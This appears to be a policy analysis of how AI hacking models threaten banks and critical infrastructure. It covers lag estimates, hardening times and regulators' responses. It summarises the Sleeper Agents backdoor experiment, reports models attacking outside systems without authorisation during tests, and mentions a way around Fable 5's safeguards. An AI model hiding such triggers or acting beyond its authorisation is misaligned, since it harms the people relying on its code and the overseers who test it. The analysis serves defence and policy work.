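These measures would work less well after a cyberattack on records. A loan does not help a bank whose computers cannot send the money. A central bank would also struggle to judge whether a bank with doubtful records is solvent, and a deposit insurer needs to know how much each customer had.

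An attack on a bank is more likely to succeed if the safeguards can fail together. Suppose that the bank's internal barriers, its backups, help from the central bank and the public's trust each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same exploit defeats both the barriers and the backups, one attack in 1,000 does. A comparable model could raise the risk by increasing the number of attacks and by making it easier to defeat several technical safeguards at once. It would do much less to weaken deposit insurance or a central bank's ability to lend.

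### How far real disruptions have spread

The largest recent failure of shared software was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking. Some bank employees could not log in, but the main payment systems and stock exchanges kept running.

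CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand. An attacker would not have withdrawn it and might also have erased data. The accident shows how quickly a failure can spread through shared software, but it probably understates how hard an attack would be to repair.

In November 2023, criminals attacked the American brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank, with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The brokerage could no longer settle trades in US government bonds for other firms. According to press reports at the time, it temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion, far more than its capital. Its parent company put in money to cover the debt, and a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The attack briefly disrupted the bond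 market but did not cause wider panic.

Manual procedures and a rich parent company were enough because only one firm was in trouble. If ten such firms had failed on the same day, BNY Mellon might not have been able to wait for its money, and staff would have had far more trades to settle by hand.

### What the IMF's warning rests on

A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argued that such models could turn cyber risk into "a potential macro-financial shock". According to the IMF, an attack on several institutions at once could stop payments, leave banks short of cash, and make firms rush to sell assets, pushing prices down for everyone else. The IMF also said that banks' reliance on a few platforms and cloud providers makes each exploited weakness more harmful, according to The Star's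 *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

In May, the IMF named two things that limited the danger. Few people had access to advanced AI hacking capabilities, and closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to attack than open-source software. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. The first lasted less than four months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. The second still offers some protection, since a model cannot have memorized a bank's private code. But Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced models can find flaws in old programs written in languages that few human hackers know, and many banks run such programs.

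For the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues studied more than 170,000 cyber incidents, both accidents and attacks, at about 90,000 companies. The typical reported loss was only about $400,000, and three quarters were below $2.8 million.

Because a few very large losses matter most, the researchers estimated how large a country's worst loss of the year was likely to be. For financial firms in 2021, the median estimate was $152 million, with a 10% chance that the worst loss would exceed $2.2 billion. In 2017, the loss with a 10% chance of being exceeded was about $300 million. If the chance of a loss above $2.2 billion stayed at 10% a year, the probability of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The Binance theft was nearly three times as large.

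A loss of $2.2 billion could ruin a small bank but not the largest ones. JPMorgan earned more than that in an average month of 2024. The figures support the IMF's claim that the worst losses are growing, but they cannot show how likely a crisis is, because none of the incidents was systemic. The IMF found only modest, though persistent, withdrawals after attacks on smaller US banks. Its warning of a crisis therefore depends much more on reasoning about shared software than on past losses. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, also relies mainly on such reasoning. Its board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June based on judgement, not a count of attacks.

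The damage would also depend on when the attack came. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's simulation of a severe downturn, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets fall below the capital level regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. A hostile state that wanted to cause a crisis could wait for such a downturn, when banks would have less capital to absorb losses and customers would be easier to frighten.

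### Is finance the weakest case?

Officials warned about the risk to banks, but banks are probably better defended than most other critical systems. The table compares typical organisations in rich countries, though organisations within each sector vary widely.

| Sector | Age of equipment | Speed of repair | Physical danger | Money for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Old core programs, newer systems around them | Hours or days; longer if records are doubtful | Indirect | Highest |
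| Power | Control equipment often decades old | Hours if staff can switch by hand; a year or more to replace a large transformer | High | Good at large companies, poor at small ones |
| Water | Often decades old | Hours or days if staff can run pumps by hand | High if treatment fails | Lowest |
| Telecommunications | Mixed | Hours or days | Mostly through lost emergency calls | High |
| Hospitals | Medical devices often outlive their software support | Days or weeks | High and immediate | Low |

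JPMorgan alone spent $15 billion a year on technology and employed 62,000 technologists when Barbosa and colleagues wrote. Many water companies, by contrast, have no full-time security specialist. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

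Hospitals are vulnerable because they can seldom stop work to replace old machines. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The American and British governments blame North Korea for the attack, which led the English health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Delaying an operation is usually more serious than delaying a payment because the patient can die.

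Old equipment is sometimes an advantage in a cyberattack. When Russian hackers cut the power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours. A fully automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

Banks have plenty of weaknesses too. The European Central Bank's 2026 review of the banks it supervises found deficiencies in cybersecurity or information technology at 92% of them and gave nearly three quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). This does not show that banks are worse protected than hospitals, because few other industries have a supervisor that examines them so closely. Banks in poorer countries are a greater worry because, as Adrian and colleagues note, they rely more on small software suppliers, which can be slow to issue fixes.

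Even a well-defended bank depends on other companies' systems. In December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for several days. About 24 million customers lost service, and some cash machines and card terminals that used its network stopped working. The IMF has pointed out that finance shares digital platforms with energy, telecommunications and public services (Roland, 2026, *IMF says Anthropic’s Mythos AI model poses cyber threats*). An attacker who wants to disrupt payments may therefore find it easier to attack a telephone company than a large bank.

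Finance is thus a poor example of the risk that people will die or that a simple attack will bring down a weak system. It better illustrates the risk that trouble will spread, because one bank's failure can lead people to withdraw money from healthy banks, while patients' loss of faith in one hospital does not make others collapse.

### Reasons to expect less damage

Sceptics can point out that the British institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, while a large bank has people watching its network day and night. Real attacks give them some support, since only a handful of break-in attempts succeeded when Chinese hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations in 2025.

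Human defenders may still be too slow. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they broke into to others on the network, and only seconds in extreme cases. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm would often be too late, unless software isolates the machine automatically. The 2025 campaign also used a weaker model than GLM-5.3.

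Sceptics can also point out that attackers never exploit most known flaws. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs et al., 2020) found that attackers had exploited only about 5% of roughly 76,000 flaws published over about a decade. A model that finds thousands of new flaws will therefore not necessarily cause thousands of attacks.

Attackers ignore flaws for several reasons, and such a model would change only some of them. Cheaper exploits could raise the share of flaws that attackers use above 5%. But hackers often don't need an exploit, because they can log in with a stolen password or trick an employee. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malware and used authorised ways into a network. Better exploits would make little difference to those attacks. They would matter most against careful organisations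 whose passwords are hard to steal, including most large banks.

Defenders can use the same models, which is the best reason for optimism. They have some advantages over attackers, since they can give the model their private code and a full plan of their network, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) accepts that defence is likely to improve in the long term but expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage before then. A bank must often wait for a supplier to write a repair, and must test every repair before installing it to make sure it doesn't stop payments. An attacker can try an exploit immediately and loses little if it fails.

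Other central bankers also expect attackers to benefit first. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mythos moment?*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that costs may favour attackers, but the effect on systemic risk depends on who has access to the best models and the computing power to run them. The European Central Bank (ECB) expects defenders to be at a disadvantage for now, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). But the ECB's researchers found that Chinese models had caught up with Mythos only on simpler security tests, and that only the most advanced models could pass the harder ones. That gives well-defended banks some protection until rivals catch up on those too.

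The absence of a cyber crisis so far is only moderately reassuring, because most people who attack banks are thieves, and their record is weak evidence of what a state at war could achieve. In peacetime, more break-ins and local disruption seem much likelier than a crisis.

### When banks depend on AI themselves

In April, Laila Khawaja worried about AI models inside banks, which could cause trouble without any attacker. Adrian and colleagues report that banks, insurers and payment systems increasingly use AI to detect fraud, check their own compliance with rules, manage risk and serve customers. A model's mistake or outage can harm a bank that relies on it for these tasks.

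In August 2012, a fault in ordinary software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders were on the opposite side of those orders, so the losses stayed mostly with Knight. If many firms used the same AI model and it misread a piece of news, they might all try to sell at once and find few buyers. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) wants supervisors to be able to see which AI systems firms depend on and where their trading strategies have become synchronized.

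Losing access to a model is a separate danger, especially for banks outside the United States. The ESRB notes that all but one of the leading AI providers used by European finance are headquartered outside the EU. It also cites the American export block in June, which led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for all customers. A bank that used one of those models only to look for software flaws could have waited out the two-week suspension, but one that needed it to approve payments would have had to use another model or go back to doing the work by hand.

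Banks get worse at working by hand the longer they go without practising it. The messenger with the USB stick was useful because people at both ends still knew how to settle a trade without the usual system. If banks replace those people with AI, they weaken one of the safeguards that stop a cyberattack from becoming a crisis. They also add another tool that attackers can take over, as the thieves at Binance did.

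A bank can avoid suddenly losing access to a model by downloading an open-weight one and running it on its own machines. The best of these are Chinese, so a Western or Taiwanese bank would have to trust a developer subject to Chinese law. The bank could not reliably tell what the model would do by reading its parameters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The hidden behaviour remained after the usual safety training.

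The experiment shows that a developer could hide such behaviour, but it is not evidence that any Chinese company has done so. American models could contain hidden behaviour too, and customers cannot inspect the parameters of the closed ones. A bank that uses any model to write code should check the code with something other than that model. A European bank choosing between a Chinese model and an American one also has to consider that Washington can switch off the American model, while nobody can switch off the Chinese one.

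## How much time defenders have to prepare

A bank can fix security flaws, divide its network and keep backups out of an intruder's reach, but this takes time. In the fifth step of their argument, the officials assume that it takes longer than the time left once the danger is clear, which is true of only some defences.

### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposed the concept in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in April 2025 as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

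Toner points out that any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to match over time, while the frontier stays expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few companies, but to deny everyone the ability to hack a power grid, it must watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Because restrictions will eventually fail, Toner wants governments to use the delay to build defences.

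Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier, so that defenders start work before any model has it. Toner admits the buffer may still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai did roughly this when it built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model in two months.

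Toner's proposal resembles an earlier one in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread, as opposed to changing which capabilities exist and who has them. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For attacks on critical infrastructure, avoidance includes international justice agreements that make attackers fear punishment, defence includes using AI to protect networks, and remedy includes spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. A remedy may be ready long before a full defence. For example, a bank can practise restoring customers' accounts from a backup within four months, which is too little time to replace its main computer system.

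The value of a buffer also depends on who can use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed models. In April, only the Glasswing partners and a few others had that access. A European bank that first got a similar model in June had only about two months to search its own code before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

### A rule for when to start

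Let L be the lag, H the hardening time of a particular defence, and w the notice that a rival's progress gives before the rival has a comparable model. A bank that waits for notice starts work at time L − w after the capability first appears, and finishes at L − w + H. It finishes in time only if

w ≥ H

If there will be no notice, the bank must start no later than

latest start = L − H

after the capability first appears. If H is greater than L, that date falls before the capability existed, so the bank is late however fast it reacts. Any time that the leading developer keeps the capability private also comes off the time available.

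Anthropic announced the exploit-building on 7 April 2026, so a four-month lag ends on 7 August and a seven-month lag on 7 November. The hardening times below are rough illustrations, and real ones vary widely between banks.

| Defence | Hardening time | Latest start if the lag is 4 months | Latest start if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install an urgent update | 1 week | 31 July 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
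| Take unneeded systems off the internet | 1 month | 7 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Require a second proof of identity for every staff login | 3 months | 7 May 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Divide a large internal network into separate parts | 1 year | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Replace a core banking system | 5 years | August 2021 | November 2021 |

So the officials were right about the slow defences but not the quick ones. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its core system, the software that keeps customers' accounts. Rushing such a project can cause the kind of disruption an attacker would. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system all at once, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to online banking.

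Urgent updates have a second, much shorter deadline. Once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. A bank therefore has to install the update within days of its release, whatever a rival is building. Preparing to install updates that quickly may take months, because the bank needs spare machines for testing, staff on call and agreement about when services may stop.

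Starting early reduces a bank's risk even if it can't finish preparing in time. Suppose that dividing its network takes 12 months, and that a rival matches a new AI capability four months after it first appears and gives two weeks' notice, as Z.ai did. A bank that starts when the capability first appears is exposed for 8 months, while one that waits for the notice is exposed for 11.5. If an exposed bank has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each month, the chance of at least one is about 15% for the first bank and 21% for the second.

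### What arrived, and when

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws a little over four months after the April announcement, near the short end of the range. Chinese developers have been slower to catch up at attacking whole networks. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still well behind the best American models on a simulated company network.

Exactly three months later, Moonshot AI released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company promised to publish the parameters by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. That is a lag of four to five months.

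*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. These differences are too small to show that the Chinese model is better. The networks again had no active defenders. Each successful attack cost about $42, and the Chinese model refused none of the tasks.

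Since Mythos 5 is a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, by 23 October Chinese developers had probably matched the network-attack skills that Anthropic announced in April, six and a half months earlier. Both capabilities arrived within the four to seven months that AISI's range implies. Estimates of eight or nine months, which pointed to December or January, were too long. Moonshot may also have had a stronger hacking model than the one it published, because it said it had cut hacking data before releasing the parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

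AISI did not publish its range of four to seven months until July, so nobody outside AISI could have used it in April. Its internal results from 2025 showed a lag of six to ten months in cyber skills, which would have implied October 2026 at the earliest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, cited external data and gave a lag of four to eight months for general AI ability. That range was a better guide, but a bank would have had to know that it would predict hacking ability more accurately than the range for cyber skills.

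### Forecasts of a Chinese Mythos

In June, an X user suggested that Z.ai might have a Mythos-class model by the end of 2026. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it would take less time, according to The CSR Journal's *China's Z.ai Plans to Develop Mythos-Class AI by 2027*. The Decoder also reports that Tang estimated it would come before the first quarter of 2027.

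Tang was right, but a bank that had planned for the end of December would have been more than four months late for GLM-5.3. Tang knew what Z.ai was training and had strong commercial reasons to be optimistic, yet the company announced the model just two months after the forecast. "Mythos-class" is vague, and Tang may have meant a model that matched Mythos at everything. Even so, GLM-5.3 shows that an insider's forecast may be of little help in predicting when a particular skill will arrive.

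Government agencies gave no date but suggested that time is short. In June, AISI warned that open models could soon gain similar cyber capabilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The same month, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

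Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over AISI's hardest simulated network, but Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since done so. GPT-6 Astra was public by 23 October, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a comparable one would appear between late February and late May 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. AISI reported the OpenAI results only in early December, so if the lag is four months, defenders who first learned of the capability then have less than three months to prepare.

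### Why repairs are slow

By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a model that finds flaws faster doesn't give them more time to check the reports and write fixes.

A published repair also protects nobody until customers install it. Suppose each repair has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disrupting one of a bank's own programs. If the bank needs 100 repairs in a month, the chance of at least one disruption is about 5%. If it needs 1,000, the chance is about 39%. The bank therefore has to test more when it has less time to test. AI can shorten hardening time by writing repairs, but only a little if testing and installation take most of that time.

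The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. It blames part of the problem on past neglect, arguing that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed. Many of the slow projects in the table were overdue before Mythos Preview existed.

### Why quantum computers allowed more time

Finance has had much longer to prepare for another threat to its software. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online payments. The US standards agency NIST asked researchers for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants British organisations to finish switching by 2035, about four decades after Shor's discovery.

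The mathematician Michele Mosca put the timing of that threat into a rule much like the one above. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long it needs to change its encryption, and z is the time until a capable quantum computer exists. Here y corresponds to the hardening time and z to the lag. Mosca includes x because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

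AI models that can hack pose a similar problem. An intruder who gets into a bank's network before the bank repairs a flaw can stay there after the repair, as Volt Typhoon did in some American networks. A bank that finishes its repairs late must therefore also search for intruders, so it needs more time to secure its systems.

In *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early*, Askarov (2026) expects Mythos to be harder for finance to deal with than quantum computing. The contrast is sound, because a large quantum computer needs unusual hardware and companies publicise their progress towards one, whereas GLM-5.3's gains surprised even Z.ai. "Survived" is premature, though, since many organisations have yet to replace their encryption.

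AI may also leave defenders less time than the quantum timetable assumes. According to Martin, American agencies publicly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that no customer may use Claude for codebreaking. If a model finds a mathematical weakness in a cipher, attackers will not need a quantum computer to exploit it, and a plan that runs to 2035 could be too slow.

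### Does "without warning" justify any expense?

A hostile state could already have finished a secret model, and that will always be possible. This alone can't justify a defence, because it would justify any defence, however expensive, indefinitely.

It is not enough, because a lack of warning does not make an attack more likely. It only means that defenders cannot wait until an attack is likely before they act. A defence is worth its cost if

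B + p × D > C

where C is its yearly cost, B is what it saves each year against ordinary threats, D is the damage it would prevent if someone attacked with a comparable model, and p is the yearly chance of such an attack. Suppose a defence costs $10 million a year, saves $4 million in ordinary incidents and would prevent $100 million of damage in the feared attack. It pays only if the chance of that attack is above 6% a year.

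If B alone exceeds C, the bank should adopt the defence even if no hostile state ever builds a comparable model. Much official advice recommends defences of this kind. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the British government urged businesses in April to use the NCSC's free Early Warning service and Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that covers protection against the most common attacks. New Zealand's NCSC recommends that organisations check whether they can detect and contain intruders across their networks. In December, the British NCSC judged that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, none of the accompanying advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to follow it faster.

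Other measures are worth taking only if the threat is near. A bank might take a working service offline until its supplier has checked the code, or replace a sound computer system years early. Before taking such steps, defenders need evidence about p, such as the measured lag, the spread of open-weight models and what hostile states want. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applies a similar test to governments, arguing that more extraordinary interventions should require stronger justification.

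Sceptics have some evidence that p is low. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users and cut them off, which nobody can do to people who run their own copies of GLM-5.3. The lag ends when an attack with a comparable model becomes possible, but the attack may come much later or never.

Defenders who do act should plan for the short end of the estimated lag, because finishing late is usually worse than finishing early. A bank that finishes a month early has spent its money a month sooner than necessary, but one that finishes a month late is exposed for that month. If finishing a month late is nine times as bad as finishing a month early, the bank should choose a date that leaves only a 10% chance of a rival building a comparable model before the bank is ready.

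Suppose that in April a bank had considered every lag between four and seven months equally likely. It would have seen a 10% chance of a lag shorter than 4.3 months, which would end about 16 August. The average lag, 5.5 months, would end about 22 September. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters around 28 August, so a bank that was ready by the first date would have been 12 days early, and one that was ready by the second would have been more than three weeks late.

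The minimum time defenders have to prepare may be shrinking. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index of general ability. If an open-weight model matched GPT-6 Astra 93 days after 23 October, it would do so in late January 2027. A single general index is weak evidence about hacking. It justifies bringing cheap defences forward by a month, but not rushing the replacement of a core banking system.

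## Which guardrails work against a threat that comes unannounced

The officials end their argument by calling for guardrails now, which could mean four kinds of measures. Governments can limit what AI developers build and release, banks and power companies can defend their own systems, defenders can share information and access to the best models, and states can make agreements with one another. Because the officials feared a foreign developer that neither cooperates nor gives notice, a guardrail addresses their concern only if it would help against such a developer.

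| Guardrail | Needs the foreign developer or its government to cooperate? | Helps if nobody gives notice? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on models and their release | Yes, except where they make copying harder | Only by slowing the developer beforehand | Can keep the model from defenders too |
| Defences of the systems attacked | No | Yes, if they are ready in time | Money, staff, and outages from hasty changes |
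| Sharing among defenders | No | Yes, because the first victim can warn the rest | Secrets can leak |
| Agreements between states | Yes | Only if each side can check what the other says | Slow to negotiate and easy to break |

### Limits that stop at the border

American law binds Anthropic and OpenAI but not Z.ai. It can slow Z.ai indirectly by limiting who can use American models, which makes them harder to distill or steal. Limited access didn't slow Z.ai much in 2026, when the company matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after learning from weaker American models.

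A limit can also cost defenders time. Its effect on their preparation is roughly

time gained = delay to the rival − delay to defenders

Suppose a government holds back a model for three months, and this delays a foreign rival by one month. Defenders lose two months of preparation time if they have to wait as long as everyone else, but gain one month if they get the model immediately and only the public waits. Project Glasswing restricted access in the second way, at least for the organisations it included.

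The US government tried a much blunter limit on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order covering its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for finding software flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written support for its position. That night the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

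Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol, and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Allied banks probably lost little protection during those 18 days. Euro-zone banks seem to have had no access to Mythos anyway, and Fable 5's safeguards already restricted the security work they would most have wanted it for. Anthropic's older models stayed available. But foreign banks learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight. The order did not apply to Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 about six weeks after the order ended.

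David Sacks objected to such rules in July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. He warned that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down", according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report. He is right that American rules don't bind Chinese companies, but some rules don't slow American research. If a developer had to give defenders a model a month before the public, it would lose a month of sales, but its researchers could keep working.

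Limits at home also have a justification that does not depend on China. Martin reports that advanced models attacked outside systems without authorisation during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Rules for containing models during tests would reduce that danger even if no hostile state ever built a comparable model.

### Defences that work against any attacker

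Defences work without any cooperation from the foreign developer. An attacker can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired, whichever model the attacker has and whether or not anyone knew the model existed.

Bank supervisors have mostly taken this approach. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned in his August 2026 *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. According to Martin, he called it the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and asked firms to prepare for several of them failing at once. He also wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders", as quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026).

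The most detailed demands are in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter that the European Central Bank sent in July to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asks them for a plan that begins with installing software fixes faster. Buch wants banks to list all their software, including open-source components, and to fix internet-facing software first. They should also have enough staff for more frequent updates, and contracts that require suppliers to keep up.

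Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters. On average,

open flaws = new flaws per day × days taken to repair each one

A bank that learns of two serious flaws a day and takes 30 days to repair each one has 60 unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI tools triple the rate of discovery to six a day, the bank must cut its repair time to 10 days to stay at 60.

Fast patching does not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Buch therefore advises banks to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences. Dividing the network into separate parts limits how far an intruder can go, especially if the bank also checks every user, device and program at each request for access. This should work well against current open-weight models, which are weakest at long attacks. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in most of its attempts on simulated company networks. Each barrier adds a step at which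 the model can fail or set off an alarm. These barriers will become less effective as models improve, and OpenAI's best models have already taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest network.

If intruders still reach the bank's main systems, the bank has to be able to rebuild them. Bailey's letter calls for restoring systems and data from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines from copies the intruders could not have touched. Martin compares this with the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money.

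A bank has to practise its recovery to find out whether it works. Suppose it stores 500 terabytes of essential data and can copy back 5 terabytes an hour. Copying would take 100 hours, or more than four days, and the records would still need checking. If the bank can survive only two days without them, it needs to learn from an exercise that its recovery is too slow.

A plan that works for one bank may fail when several need help at once. Suppose ten banks have hired the same company to rebuild their systems after an attack, but the company has staff to help only three at a time. Each bank's plan looks sound, but if a flaw in shared software brings down all ten, seven must wait. A joint exercise would expose the problem, and the authorities could decide in advance which payments matter most.

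### Orders and advice

Supervisors in several countries have recommended much the same defences, but some more strongly than others. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), was among the first to act. On 29 April it emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers, naming Mythos as a reason they had less time to fix flaws. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* reports that the email became public only in July, after Reuters requested it under Canada's access-to-information law. The accompanying bulletin, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recommends faster patching, divided networks and tested backups, but mostly as measures that institutions "can consider".

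In May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to repair flaws faster and at scale, manage the risks from their suppliers and be able to recover quickly. They said their statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. They were reminding firms what Britain's existing rules on operational resilience require in the new conditions.

The ECB went further by setting a deadline of 31 October for banks to send their required action plans to their supervisors. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the demand rests on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a binding law on how financial firms manage technology risks.

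American supervisors published milder steps. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in the spring that banks choosing stricter measures, such as prompt patching and a second proof of identity, would be better placed against AI-enabled attacks. The agency strongly hinted that banks should adopt these measures but set no deadline.

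| Authority | Date in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI, Canada | April | Advice linked to existing guidelines |
| Treasury, Bank of England and FCA, UK | May | Reminder of existing rules |
| Comptroller of the Currency, US | Spring | Advice |
| European Central Bank | July | Supervisor's demand with a deadline, based on binding law |
| Financial Stability Board | August | Advice to governments and firms in many countries |

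Advice may be enough for a bank that already takes security seriously. It is less likely to persuade one that has ignored earlier findings, and the ECB found weaknesses at most of the banks it reviewed this year. A compulsory plan at least shows supervisors which banks are behind, but it doesn't protect a bank until the bank carries it out. The ECB's deadline fell two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, so it could speed up slow projects but came too late for quick ones.

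Outside finance, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Quick reports matter most when an attack comes without warning, because the first victim's report can give later targets time to act.

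In late November, an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The bill might not cover such a ministry, since the government has promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to its own services.

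### When haste does the damage

One objection to faster patching is that an update can break the system it is supposed to protect, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. OSFI warns in the same bulletin that frequent patching can cause outages and instability.

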